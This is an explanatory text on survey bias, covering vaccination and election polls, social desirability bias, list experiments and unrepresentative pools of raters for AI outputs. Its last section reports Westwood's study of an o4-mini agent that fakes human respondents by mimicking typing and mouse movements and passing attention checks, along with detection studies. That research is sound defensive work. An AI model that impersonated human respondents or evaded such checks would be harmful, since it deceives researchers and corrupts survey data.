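### Three surveys of vaccination

Calculating ρ requires the true population mean, which is usually unknown. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

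| Survey | Answers | How it found respondents | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Facebook news feed | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | texts and emails to households | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | panel recruited by post | 4.2 |

The smallest survey, run by Ipsos, was the most accurate. Its 95 percent intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC figure. In April 2021, a week of Facebook responses had an effective sample size of less than 10. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. The Census Bureau could contact only the roughly 81 percent of households for which it had a phone number or email address.

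The CDC's count has errors too, because states report some doses late. Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the count was off by 5 or 10 percent, and found that an error of that size could not explain the gap between the surveys and the count.

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the paper. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but objected to the conclusion that this made its data nearly worthless. They argued that the data defect correlation suits only one goal, estimating a population average. They had designed the survey to detect sudden local rises in symptoms, which requires a very large sample but not an accurate overall level.

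Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the 50 states by vaccination rate as well as the Facebook survey did. On 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst dates, it would have needed nearly 4,000 people. By the summer, it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. The survey's ranking improved because the states' vaccination rates had moved further apart, even though its overall error was growing. Bradley and colleagues' figures also show this improvement, with the rank correlation between the survey and the CDC data rising from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

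The reply also objects that the formula has no separate term for measurement error. If unvaccinated respondents claim to have had the vaccine, the overestimate raises ρ just as it would if too many vaccinated people had responded. Bradley and colleagues define ρ as a measure of bias from any source, so the arithmetic is still correct. But a survey designer cannot tell from a large ρ whether to recruit different people or ask a better question.

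Later evidence partly supports both sides. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, studied the Facebook survey in the United States and India. In India it overestimated vaccination by 39 percentage points in the median week, when it had 25,000 answers and an effective sample size of 2. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people was closer but still 16 points too high, so a small, carefully designed survey can also be inaccurate.

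Comparisons held up far better. For the American data, Yang and colleagues report these medians over several months of 2021.

| What the survey estimates | Typical error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults vaccinated | 12.8 | 15 |
| Change from one week to the next | 0.7 | 10,113 |

The survey also measured the gap between women and men much more accurately than the overall rate, though it understated the gap. The bias was nearly the same for both groups and in neighbouring weeks, so most of it cancelled, just as a constant shift in ratings cancels when raters compare two answers.

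Bradley and colleagues had warned that the trend was also wrong, because the overestimate grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. The two findings are compatible, because an error of 0.7 points in one week's change is small but adds up to about ten points if it goes in the same direction for 14 weeks.

In political polls the bias can also change with the news. Gelman and his colleagues found that a candidate's supporters become more willing to answer when the candidate is doing well, so small changes in opinion appear as large swings in the polls. Comparisons between two weeks are then less trustworthy than either side of the vaccine dispute would like, because the event that prompts the comparison also changes who responds.

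### What weighting can correct

An uncorrected election survey can be almost as unreliable as the Facebook survey. The preprint *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied Meng's formula to the Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 American adults around the 2024 election. The average data defect correlation for Trump voters across the states was −0.0044, close to the −0.0045 that Meng reported for 2016. At that value, 4,222 respondents in Texas have an effective sample size of 19, and 88 respondents in Wyoming have one of 17. The two effective sample sizes are similar because both samples cover about the same share of their state's voters, and the formula depends on that share.

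These numbers overstate the error in a finished poll. Chooi deliberately used unweighted data, because the study's weights draw on the 2024 results and would have removed the bias after the fact. The figure for Texas also includes respondents who did not vote, and it seems to use the average correlation over all states, since that average reproduces the effective sample sizes reported for the largest and smallest states. Adjusting for turnout shrank the average correlation to −0.0030, which would give the same number of Texans an effective sample size of only about 41. The study had also picked its respondents to match American adults on traits such as gender and race, so even the unweighted data did not come from a raw sample.

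Published polls are much more accurate. The 60 national polls in the 2024 review overstated Harris's margin by 2.5 points on average. That is about 1.25 points of vote share, the typical error of a random sample of 1,600 people. Most of the improvement comes from weighting, in which pollsters count some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one so that the sample matches the population.

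Suppose 40 percent of voters have a degree, but 60 percent of respondents do. If 60 percent of graduates and 40 percent of everyone else support a candidate, her overall support is 48 percent, but the unweighted poll shows 52. Weighting each graduate's response by two-thirds and each non-graduate's by one and a half brings the result back to 48.

This works because graduates who answer have the same views as graduates who do not, and likewise for non-graduates. Suppose instead that non-graduates who oppose the candidate are especially unwilling to respond, so 45 percent of the non-graduates in the sample support her. The weighted poll then gives her 51 percent. Weighting on education cannot remove the remaining three-point error, because the missing people have the same education as the respondents who represent them.

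The Facebook vaccination survey did not weight on education, and only 21 percent of its weighted sample had no education beyond high school, compared with 39 percent of adults. Household Pulse did weight on education. Its weighted sample matched the population exactly on education and came close on race, but it still overestimated the vaccination rate by 14 percentage points. Weighting also increases random error, because a few people with large weights can move the result. Based on the design effects that Bradley and colleagues report, Household Pulse's 75,000 weighted responses were only as precise as about 16,000 unweighted ones, before accounting for bias.

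Pasek and colleagues tested weighting on 2024 data that pollsters had shared. Without weights, the samples overstated the Democratic margin by 8.6 points on average. Weighting on demographic traits reduced this overstatement to 5.5 points, and adding people's 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4, although 11 of the 59 samples had no data on past vote.

Pollsters knew that their 2016 samples had too few white voters without degrees, and by 2020 they had adjusted for education. Yet the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) described the 2020 error as "of an unusual magnitude". Its review found that national polls overstated Biden's lead by 3.9 points and state polls by 4.3, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *US pollsters mark worst performance in 40 years in 2020 campaign* (2021). National polls last missed by more in 1980, when they overestimated support for Jimmy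 Carter by six points, as *Pre-election polls in 2020 had the largest errors in 40 years* (2021) reported.

The 2020 task force could not establish the cause of the error, only that it was "consistent with systemic non-response", as the Center for Politics noted. Election results show the total vote, but not how the people who refused a particular poll voted. Gelman reasons by elimination. Polls that adjusted for demographics and partisanship were still off by about two points of vote share, there was little late news to change minds, and he doubts that many Trump supporters would take a poll only to lie in it. That leaves differences in turnout and in willingness to respond among people who look the same in the pollster's data.

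*How US pollsters underestimated Trump's support?* (TRT World, 2024) reports that white Democrats were 16 percent likelier than white Republicans to respond to the latest New York Times/Siena polls at the time. In a group split evenly between the parties, that difference alone would make the sample 54 percent Democratic. Weighting on race would not correct this, because everyone in the group is white, but weighting on party would, unless the Republicans who respond are also less supportive of Trump than those who don't.

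### When pollsters share the correction

Past vote is an attractive weighting variable because most people vote for the same party again. By 2024, almost 70 percent of national polls weighted on party or past vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). The benefit depends on the pollster's existing weighting. In *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*, Pew Research Center expects past vote to have little further effect on its own panel, which it already weights on party.

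But people misremember or misstate how they voted in the last election, and some did not vote in it. Pasek and colleagues found that people who had skipped the 2020 election leaned Republican in 2024, and that polls underestimated their share of the electorate. A pollster who makes the sample match the previous electorate will miss some of the change if the new electorate is different.

Such methods also make polls agree with each other. In the presidential battleground states, the typical spread of polls around their state's average fell from 3.3 points in 2020 to 2.3 in 2024. Some observers suspected herding, in which pollsters adjust their results to match those of other firms. Pasek and colleagues reasoned that a herding firm's polls would be closer to the polls published just before them than to those published just after. They found no such pattern overall. But when they reweighted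 all the raw samples the same way, the spread shrank to about the level in the published polls. The firms had made similar choices rather than copying each other's numbers, and their polls still erred in the same direction.

In 2026 some of those choices seem to have backfired. Pollsters had spent years trying not to underestimate Republican support again. ČT24's *Americké průzkumy se opět spletly, tentokrát podcenily demokraty*, from the Czech public broadcaster, reports that the Times/Siena polls gave more weight to respondents who seemed likely to lean Republican, based partly on the car they drove. Polls then put Democrats about nine points ahead in the national House vote, but Democrats were on course to win it by 13 or 14.

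The pollster G. Elliott Morris blames the models that predict who will vote. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) describes his own final poll, in which respondents who said they would definitely vote had backed Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024. The people who voted in 2026 had backed her by about 5, so the sample contained roughly the right mix. But his turnout model assumed that Harris voters would turn out at 1.06 times the rate of Trump voters, when the true ratio was about 1.14, and this moved the estimate towards the Republicans.

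Morris also found 32 cases in which pollsters published separate figures for registered and likely voters. In 25 of them the likely-voter figure was more Republican, and in those 25 it missed the result by 4.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the registered-voter figure. This gap is weaker evidence against the turnout models than it seems, because in a year when polls understated Democrats, the more Republican of two figures will nearly always be the worse one. The comparison does show that the turnout models usually pushed in the same direction, and by enough to matter. In 2024, by contrast, polls with detailed turnout models had been slightly more accurate than the rest.

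Nonresponse may still have contributed to the error. Morris acknowledges that his check would not detect a shortage of Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats, and Pew Research Center says it is too early to identify the cause. Pew also notes that Democratic supporters were more likely to take surveys in 2026, so the raw samples probably included too many of them, even though the published polls underestimated the party's support.

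## Social desirability bias in surveys

Social desirability bias is the error that arises when people give answers they expect others to approve of instead of true ones. It can make a poll wrong even if everyone contacted takes part. In the 1952 American National Election Study, 74 percent of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63 percent. The gap arose partly because of who took part in the survey and partly because some respondents falsely said they had voted.

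### Who misreports, and to whom

If a survey asks about drug use, people who take no drugs have no reason to lie, but some of those who do will deny it. The error therefore depends on the trait being measured, and it consistently goes toward underreporting.

Suppose 30 percent of a population hold an unpopular view, a fifth of them deny it, and everyone else answers truthfully. Any large survey will give an estimate of about 0.30 × 0.80, or 24 percent. By the formula for effective sample size, this 6-point error makes the survey at most as accurate as 0.21/0.06², or about 58, honest answers, even if a million people respond.

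For a view people are reluctant to admit, the bias is the share of people who hold it multiplied by the share of those holders who deny it. For something people are proud of, such as voting, the bias is the share of people who did not do it multiplied by the share of that group who claim they did.

Comparisons between groups are safe only if the groups are about equally reluctant. In this example they are not.

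| Group | Hold the view (%) | Share of holders who deny it (%) | Report the view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 10 | 27 |
| Y | 35 | 30 | 24.5 |

The survey puts Y two and a half points behind when it is actually five points ahead. If a fifth of holders in each group had denied the view, the survey would have found 24 and 28 percent, preserving the correct order but slightly narrowing the gap. As with averaged ratings, a larger sample only makes the survey more certain to produce the wrong order.

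Groups can differ in this way because they answer to different audiences. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people misreport on a sensitive question only if they have an audience in mind, think it can learn or guess their answer, think it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving another. The audience might be the interviewer, a spouse in the next room or the government, and the consequences can range from embarrassment to prison. Blair and colleagues prefer the broader term "sensitivity bias" because fear is not the same as wanting approval. *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007), a study of racial attitudes, similarly treats a strong wish for approval, a lack of privacy and a clear idea of the desirable answer as each necessary, but none as sufficient.

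Respondents can also give socially desirable answers to preserve their own self-image, and privacy doesn't help much with this. Someone who likes to think of himself as a good citizen may claim to have voted even on an anonymous form. Someone asked what she wants from an AI system's answers may say she values accuracy over flattery because she prefers to think so.

### Answers checked against records

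The most direct way to measure misreporting is to compare people's answers with records. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2010) asked recent university graduates about creditable and embarrassing parts of their academic careers and checked the answers against the university's files. They randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web form. Those who used the web form disclosed more sensitive information and were more accurate than those who spoke to an interviewer, with the automated voice in between.

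Without records to check answers against, a difference between telephone and web answers is hard to interpret, because the two methods may also attract different people. Kreuter and colleagues note that most earlier comparisons had this problem. They also found that graduates' actual records affected whether they considered a question sensitive, as one would expect if only people with something to hide feel pressure to give a desirable answer.

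Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed research and found that misreporting was common across topics such as illegal drugs, abortion and sexual behaviour. It depended on the design of the survey and on whether the respondent had anything embarrassing to report. Blair and colleagues cite Tourangeau and Yan's finding that between 30 and 70 percent of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use.

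Voting is the best-studied case, because American states keep public records of who voted. In *Validation*, Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012) had a commercial data firm match respondents in a large online survey to these records for the 2008 presidential election. About 62 percent of eligible Americans voted that year. Among the respondents, 68.5 percent had voted and 84.3 percent said they had. About 7 points of the survey's 23-point overestimate came from who took part, and about 16 points came from misreporting.

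Nearly all of the false answers overstated voting. Of the people with no recorded vote, 52 percent claimed to have voted, while 99 percent of recorded voters reported their vote correctly. The same respondents almost never misreported their race, party registration or whether they had voted by post or in person.

The false claims also make surveys exaggerate how different voters are from nonvoters, because the nonvoters most likely to say they voted are educated, well-off and interested in politics, as voters tend to be. When Ansolabehere and Hersh used voting records instead of people's answers, the usual predictors, such as demographics and partisanship, explained only a third to a half as much about who votes.

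Other researchers have blamed the records, and a truthful voter whom the matching fails to find will indeed look like a nonvoter who lied. *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records* (Enamorado and Imai, 2020) used open-source software to link two surveys from 2016 with a file of more than 180 million registered voters. Failed matches cannot explain why 30 to 40 percent of the nonvoters who were found in the file claimed to have voted. Ansolabehere and Hersh also found that the same kinds of people overclaimed in the counties with the best records.

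The share of the gap that comes from false claims varies from study to study. Enamorado and Imai cite an analysis of a 2012 survey that attributed six points to misreporting, four to nonresponse and three to the survey itself, which had prompted some respondents to vote. Surveys overestimate turnout in other countries too. *The Accuracy and Value of Voter Validation in National Surveys* cites an analysis of 130 studies in 43 countries, in which the gap between reported and official turnout averaged 13 percent.

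### Hiding the individual answer

Most opinions can't be checked against records, so researchers try to give people less reason to lie. They can use a web form, a secret ballot box or questions played through headphones. None of these makes the estimate less precise, but respondents may still suspect that someone will later link their answers to their names. List experiments and randomised response give more protection, because even the researcher can't tell what a particular person answered.

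Blair and colleagues explain the list experiment with a survey that Kramon ran after Kenya's 2007 election. He randomly divided respondents into groups. One group heard four harmless statements, for example that politicians had put up posters in their area, and said how many were true of them but not which ones. Another group heard the same four and a fifth, that they had voted for a party or politician because they were given money. A person in this group who answered "two" did not reveal whether the fifth statement was one of them.

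Because the groups were random, they should have had the same average on the four harmless statements, and any difference had to come from the fifth. The counts that Blair and colleagues reprint average 1.73 for the short list and 1.96 for the long one. The difference of 0.23 means that about 23 percent of respondents had sold their vote, clearly more than admitted it when asked directly. For another group, the fifth statement was only about receiving money, and the list and the direct question gave similar results. Kenyans seemed willing to say that a politician had paid them, but not that the money had influenced their vote.

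By the same calculation, only 20 percent had received money, which is lower than the estimated share who had sold their vote for it. Each estimate has a standard error of about five points, so the discrepancy is noise, but it shows how imprecise the method is.

A list experiment works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. It doesn't protect someone for whom all five statements are true, since answering "five" reveals that each one is. It also can't detect what people hide from themselves.

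Randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance instead of a list. In one simple version, each respondent rolls a die that the interviewer cannot see. Anyone who rolls a 1 says yes, anyone who rolls a 6 says no, and everyone else answers truthfully. A yes might come from the person or from the die, but the researcher knows how often the die forces each answer, so

share who say yes = 1/6 + 2/3 × true share

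If 36.7 percent say yes, subtracting 16.7 and dividing by two-thirds gives a true share of 30 percent. This calculation assumes that people follow the rules, but a respondent with nothing to hide may not want to say yes to a question about a crime just because she rolled a 1.

Both methods protect people by adding noise. If the true share is 30 percent, 2,000 answers given with the die are only as precise as about 800 truthful answers to a direct question. List experiments usually lose much more precision. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a typical list experiment. A list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision, because only half of them see the sensitive statement and the other statements add variance to the answers. Giving everyone two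 different lists, with the sensitive statement in one of them, roughly halves the variance.

A somewhat biased direct question can therefore be a better choice than a list experiment. According to Blair and colleagues, a list experiment with 1,000 people gets closer to the truth only if the direct question is off by more than 5.5 points, or 4 points with 2,000 people. List experiments are even weaker at comparing groups. With 2,000 people, they reliably detect only differences larger than 20 points, so they would be nearly useless for discovering that Y is really five points ahead of X.

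### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues combined 264 list experiments, run up to the end of 2017, on topics where researchers had expected misreporting. They subtracted each list estimate from the result of a direct question, so a plus sign in the table means that people reported more of something when asked directly.

| Topic | Studies | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
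| Support for an authoritarian regime | 21 | +14 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | 13 | −8 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8 |
| Having voted | 10 | +7 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | 16 | −1 |

Social desirability bias is largest where giving the wrong answer could be dangerous. It also varies a lot within a topic. For support of authoritarian regimes, Blair and colleagues expect the middle half of biases to lie between 5 and 24 points.

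The researchers had expected people to hide racist views, but respondents admitted slightly more prejudice when asked directly, and none of the three averages for prejudice differs clearly from zero. An earlier list experiment on same-sex marriage, by Lax and colleagues, also found no clear bias. The evidence of honest answers is strongest for these two topics and for race, party and voting method, which Ansolabehere and Hersh checked against records.

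But the evidence for honesty about prejudice is weaker than the evidence from records. Blair and colleagues say they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most cases, but smaller ones remain possible. In 98 of the 264 experiments, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. A difference near zero could also mean the list did not make people feel safe enough to be honest.

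These results can be hard to interpret, as those for turnout show. The average of +7 is uncertain enough that the true value could be zero, and Blair and colleagues conclude that shame explains at most a small part of the false claims and poor memory explains the rest. Ansolabehere and Hersh disagree about memory, because forgetful people should make mistakes in both directions and nearly all of the interviews took place within two weeks of the election. Seven points would also be almost half of the 16 points of misreporting that Ansolabehere and Hersh found. The two findings could both be right if many nonvoters want to believe that they voted, because they would then also count voting as true of themselves on a list.

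### The shy Trump voter

After Donald Trump won in 2016, some observers suggested that his supporters had been too embarrassed to admit their choice to pollsters. The polling error alone cannot show whether this happened. Suppose half of voters support a candidate and a poll finds 47 percent. This could happen if everyone was equally likely to respond but 6 percent of her supporters said they would vote for someone else. It could also happen if everyone was honest but only 89 of her supporters responded for every 100 other voters. Both explanations predict the same result in every large sample, and pollsters cannot check answers against records of how people voted because the ballot is secret.

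Coppock (2017), in *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?*, used a list experiment to test whether Trump supporters were hiding their preference from pollsters. In September 2016, an online poll asked 5,290 American adults directly whom they would vote for, and 32.5 percent named Trump. Later in the same survey, half saw a list of three policies, such as a ban on assault weapons, and said how many they would vote for. The other half saw the same list with a vote for Trump added. The averages were 1.548 and 1.843, which puts Trump's support at 29.6 percent. If supporters had been hiding their preference, the list estimate should have been higher than the direct one.

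The *Errata* to the paper give the difference as 3.0 points, with a standard error of 3.3. The direct question could therefore have understated support by up to about 3.5 points without contradicting the experiment. If three percent of voters had told pollsters they were for Clinton and then voted for Trump, the margin would have moved by six points, about the size of the forecast's error in Wisconsin.

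The list method also seems to have undercounted Trump's supporters. Among people who had openly said they supported him, the estimate should have been 100 percent, but it was 86 percent. Missing a seventh of the open supporters lowers the overall estimate by about 4.6 points, which is more than the difference between the two methods. Coppock acknowledges that at least one of the method's assumptions failed, but he argues that his conclusion still holds. Among those who had not named Trump, estimated support was only 3.3 percent, not distinguishable from zero. He also found no sign of hidden support among independents or college graduates. The experiment is good evidence against a large hidden vote, but there could still have been a small one.

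It also covers only online polls, where people may feel less pressure. During the primaries, Trump polled about six points worse with live interviewers than online, though the gap narrowed before the general election. Shyness could have caused the gap, but so could a difference in who answers the telephone. Coppock points out that online polls, like telephone polls, failed to predict a Trump victory, so shyness towards interviewers could not have been the whole problem.

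Enns, Lagodny and Schuldt (2017), in *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Polls*, argue that nonresponse and late decisions cannot fully explain the result, and that hidden Trump supporters may also have mattered. In two surveys from October 2016, which they describe in Good Authority's *Why the polls missed in 2016*, more than 20 percent of respondents named neither Clinton nor Trump. Some of these people may have been Trump supporters who avoided the question. Such evasion is harder to detect than lying, because a person who says "undecided" may be telling the truth.

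Boyle, Dayton and colleagues (2023) write in *The Shy Respondent and Propensity to Participate in Surveys* that lying does not seem to explain the polls' error in 2020. They note that the polling profession's review rejected reluctance to admit support for Trump as the cause and suspected nonresponse instead. They suggest that the shy people may have been the ones who never answered the pollster.

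## Whose ratings of AI outputs are collected

Most ratings of AI outputs come from annotators hired by developers, crowdworkers on online panels, volunteers on public voting sites, or users who press a feedback button in a product. People choose to join these pools, and they join in different ways, so an average rating from one pool may not hold for another or for the many people who never rate anything.

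### How people become raters

Developers choose the annotators they hire and give them written instructions, as OpenAI did with the 15 people who scored its news summaries. Instructions make scores more consistent, but the annotators are applying the developer's standard. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) point out in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that such work often relies on a company's narrow definition of a good answer, and that rating datasets usually contain little information about the raters.

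Crowdworkers sign up with a platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pays them for short online tasks. They select themselves twice, by joining the platform and by choosing tasks. Prolific's workers outside the United States and Britain are concentrated in the rest of Europe and North America.

Raters on public voting sites are volunteers who find the sites on their own. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), they vote on answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues described the site's data as coming from a narrow community that mostly brought coding and other practical tasks.

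The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, which opened in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had received more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. About 89 percent of the data is in French. Visitors tick a consent box, but they need no account and receive no payment.

This makes it easy to take part, but it also means the site doesn't record voters' age, education or occupation. Termignon and colleagues say that voters are disproportionately people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools and other institutions adds to the skew. A national programme for teaching digital skills has built compar:IA into its AI course. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA through the course in 2026, about five times the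 number of people who had visited since the site opened. The ranking could therefore change because different people are voting, even if nobody's preferences change.

Even among visitors, many opinions go unrecorded. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses the July 2026 release of compar:IA data, which has 641,277 turns of conversation and about 208,000 reactions, so roughly two-thirds of turns have no rating. The share of conversations without a rating may be smaller, because people can react once after several turns. Excluding ties and other languages leaves 137,293 votes. In 19 percent of these, the voter had picked which two models to compare.

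### What a feedback button records

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are satisfied. Satisfied users press the feedback button 2 percent of the time, and the rest press it 1 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 users, 100 satisfied ones press thumbs-up and 50 others press thumbs-down, so recorded approval is 100/150, or 67 percent. It would be the same with ten million users. The data defect correlation is only about 0.04, but by Meng's formula the estimate is no more accurate than one from nine users picked at random, however many presses are collected at these rates.

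These cases all look the same in the data, so the developer can't work backwards from the recorded figure without knowing how willing each group was to press the button.

| Users who are satisfied (%) | Satisfied users who press (%) | Other users who press (%) | Recorded approval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 67 |
| 67 | 1 | 1 | 67 |
| 80 | 1 | 2 | 67 |

Comparing two versions of the chatbot is safer, as long as satisfied and dissatisfied users each press the button at the same rate for both versions. If a new version satisfies 60 percent of users instead of 50, recorded approval rises from 67 to 75 percent. But if the new version's satisfied users are content rather than delighted, and press the button only 1.2 percent of the time, recorded approval falls from 67 to 64 percent even though more users are satisfied.

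On a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, a habit of voting only when pleased doesn't favour either model. The result still depends on who votes. If 60 percent of visitors slightly prefer one answer and 40 percent strongly prefer the other, and people with strong preferences vote twice as often, the answer most visitors prefer gets only 43 percent of the votes.

Unlike election polls, these pools can't be checked against an official count, and they often have no defined population. Votes on compar:IA might represent the site's visitors, French speakers who use chatbots, or everyone in France, and they could represent the visitors well but the country badly. Without a count, nobody can calculate the data defect correlation. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that the votes can't be weighted either, because weighting requires knowing who voted. They call the site's ranking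 "indicative rather than definitive".

A critic who suspects that a public ranking is wrong for ordinary users also has no equivalent of an election result to check it against, and would have to collect ratings from a better sample.

The prompts can also be unrepresentative, even when the voters are representative. This problem has no close equivalent in a poll where everyone answers the same question. Visitors to a voting site may type short questions to test the models instead of bringing real work. On compar:IA, they also know that the site may publish what they write, which discourages confidential or professional questions.

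### How rankings change with the sample

The PRISM dataset links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can compare groups of raters. In late 2023 Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking Prolific workers. They matched a British and an American sample to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 separate country studies for the rest of the world. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the 1,396 whose data Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* lived in only 35.

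Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from an AI system. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of the 21 models answered each opening prompt. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", continued talking to the model they had rated highest, and finally explained their choice. The researchers did not define a good answer, and they told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated answers.

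In PRISM, the ranking of models depended on who rated them and what the conversations were about. Among participants in the United States, palm-2 fell four places from its overall rank. In Asia llama-7b fell seven, and in Africa mistral-7b rose seven. The small open model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could choose any subject. When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes, OpenAI's GPT models did much better than in PRISM. They suggest that differences in the prompts, the people or the incentives could explain the gap.

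Some of this movement is probably due to chance, because the regional shifts are the largest among many combinations of model and group, and some of the groups are small. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, preferences were spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so modest differences in rank don't mean much at that sample size.

In another, more informative test, they let a small group choose its favourite model, then measured how well that model suited other people. Models chosen by groups of 100 American men tended to suit Americans as a whole less well than models chosen by 100 people from the representative sample. Models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans suited the whole population better than the representative groups' choices did, but left non-white Americans worse off. No model was the favourite more than 45 percent of the time, even though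 participants saw at most four answers at once.

Follow-up work suggests that personal taste is hard to use. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants two years later. In a blind test, participants compared a model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings with one that was also adapted to their own ratings. The personalized model did only slightly better. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, information about the individual improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the pooled ratings improved them by 1.11 points.

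Chen and colleagues found stable differences between participants, especially in how much they cared about an answer's length. With a median of six conversations per person, the study had too little data to estimate those differences well, so it doesn't establish that people mostly agree.

Arena's votes also fit a single ranking poorly. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that one overall ranking correctly predicted the winner with more than 70 percent confidence in only about 11 percent of votes. A set of five rankings, built from votes in particular languages and on particular tasks, did far better. The low figure is partly unavoidable, because no ranking can predict the winner between two models of similar quality with high confidence. And since the five rankings differ by task as well as language, they don't show how much of the disagreement comes from differences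 between voters.

### Raters who use language models

Counting raters assumes that each one is a person making a separate judgement. A crowdworker who pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits its choice reports the chatbot's preference. If many crowdworkers do this, their ratings share the chatbot's mistakes.

Suppose 55 percent of raters who judge for themselves prefer answer B, but the rest of the panel relies on the same chatbot, which always picks A. In a large panel, A wins once the chatbot users exceed about 9 percent. This is the worst case, since people use different chatbots and a chatbot's choices vary. But *PRISM-X* suggests that the concern is reasonable. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each returning participant. The simulated raters ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they were much more alike than the real people and more influenced by the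 order in which answers appeared.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) showed that software can now complete surveys without a person. He built a program around OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave each run an invented age, education, income and home state. The program kept its answers consistent, simulated mouse movements and typed with plausible mistakes. It failed only 10 of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch respondents who aren't reading. When asked to do something few humans can, such as quote the Constitution exactly, it nearly always declined to try.

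Westwood also looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. So few were needed because the race was close, and the result of a vote between two similar AI models would be just as easy to change.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a single survey is much easier than surviving on a panel. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a history of each member, check their devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. A fake respondent would need to build up a credible account without setting off these checks. (One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's article rejected their reply.)

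Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested seven survey platforms using five checks, including typing rhythm and hidden instructions that only software would read. Every commercial AI agent given simple instructions failed at least one check. The researchers also gave the survey to 211 people in person to measure how often the checks wrongly flag people.

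| Source of respondents | Respondents | Failed at least one check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4 |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0 |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8 |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8 |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3 |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6 |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0 |

Prolific's rate did not clearly differ from that of the people tested in person. MTurk, where the problem was worst, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

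A larger comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found far fewer agents. Among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, its main test flagged 11 to 16 percent on MTurk and 1 percent or less everywhere else. The flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. In a trial, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans, but Retraction Watch quotes Westwood's objection that outside researchers cannot test it.

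The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues say their checks could also catch people who look up answers or paste in text, whereas Prolific's main test checks for software operating the browser. Both studies found the most problems on MTurk. Fully automated respondents therefore seem to be rare on the better panels, at least for now.

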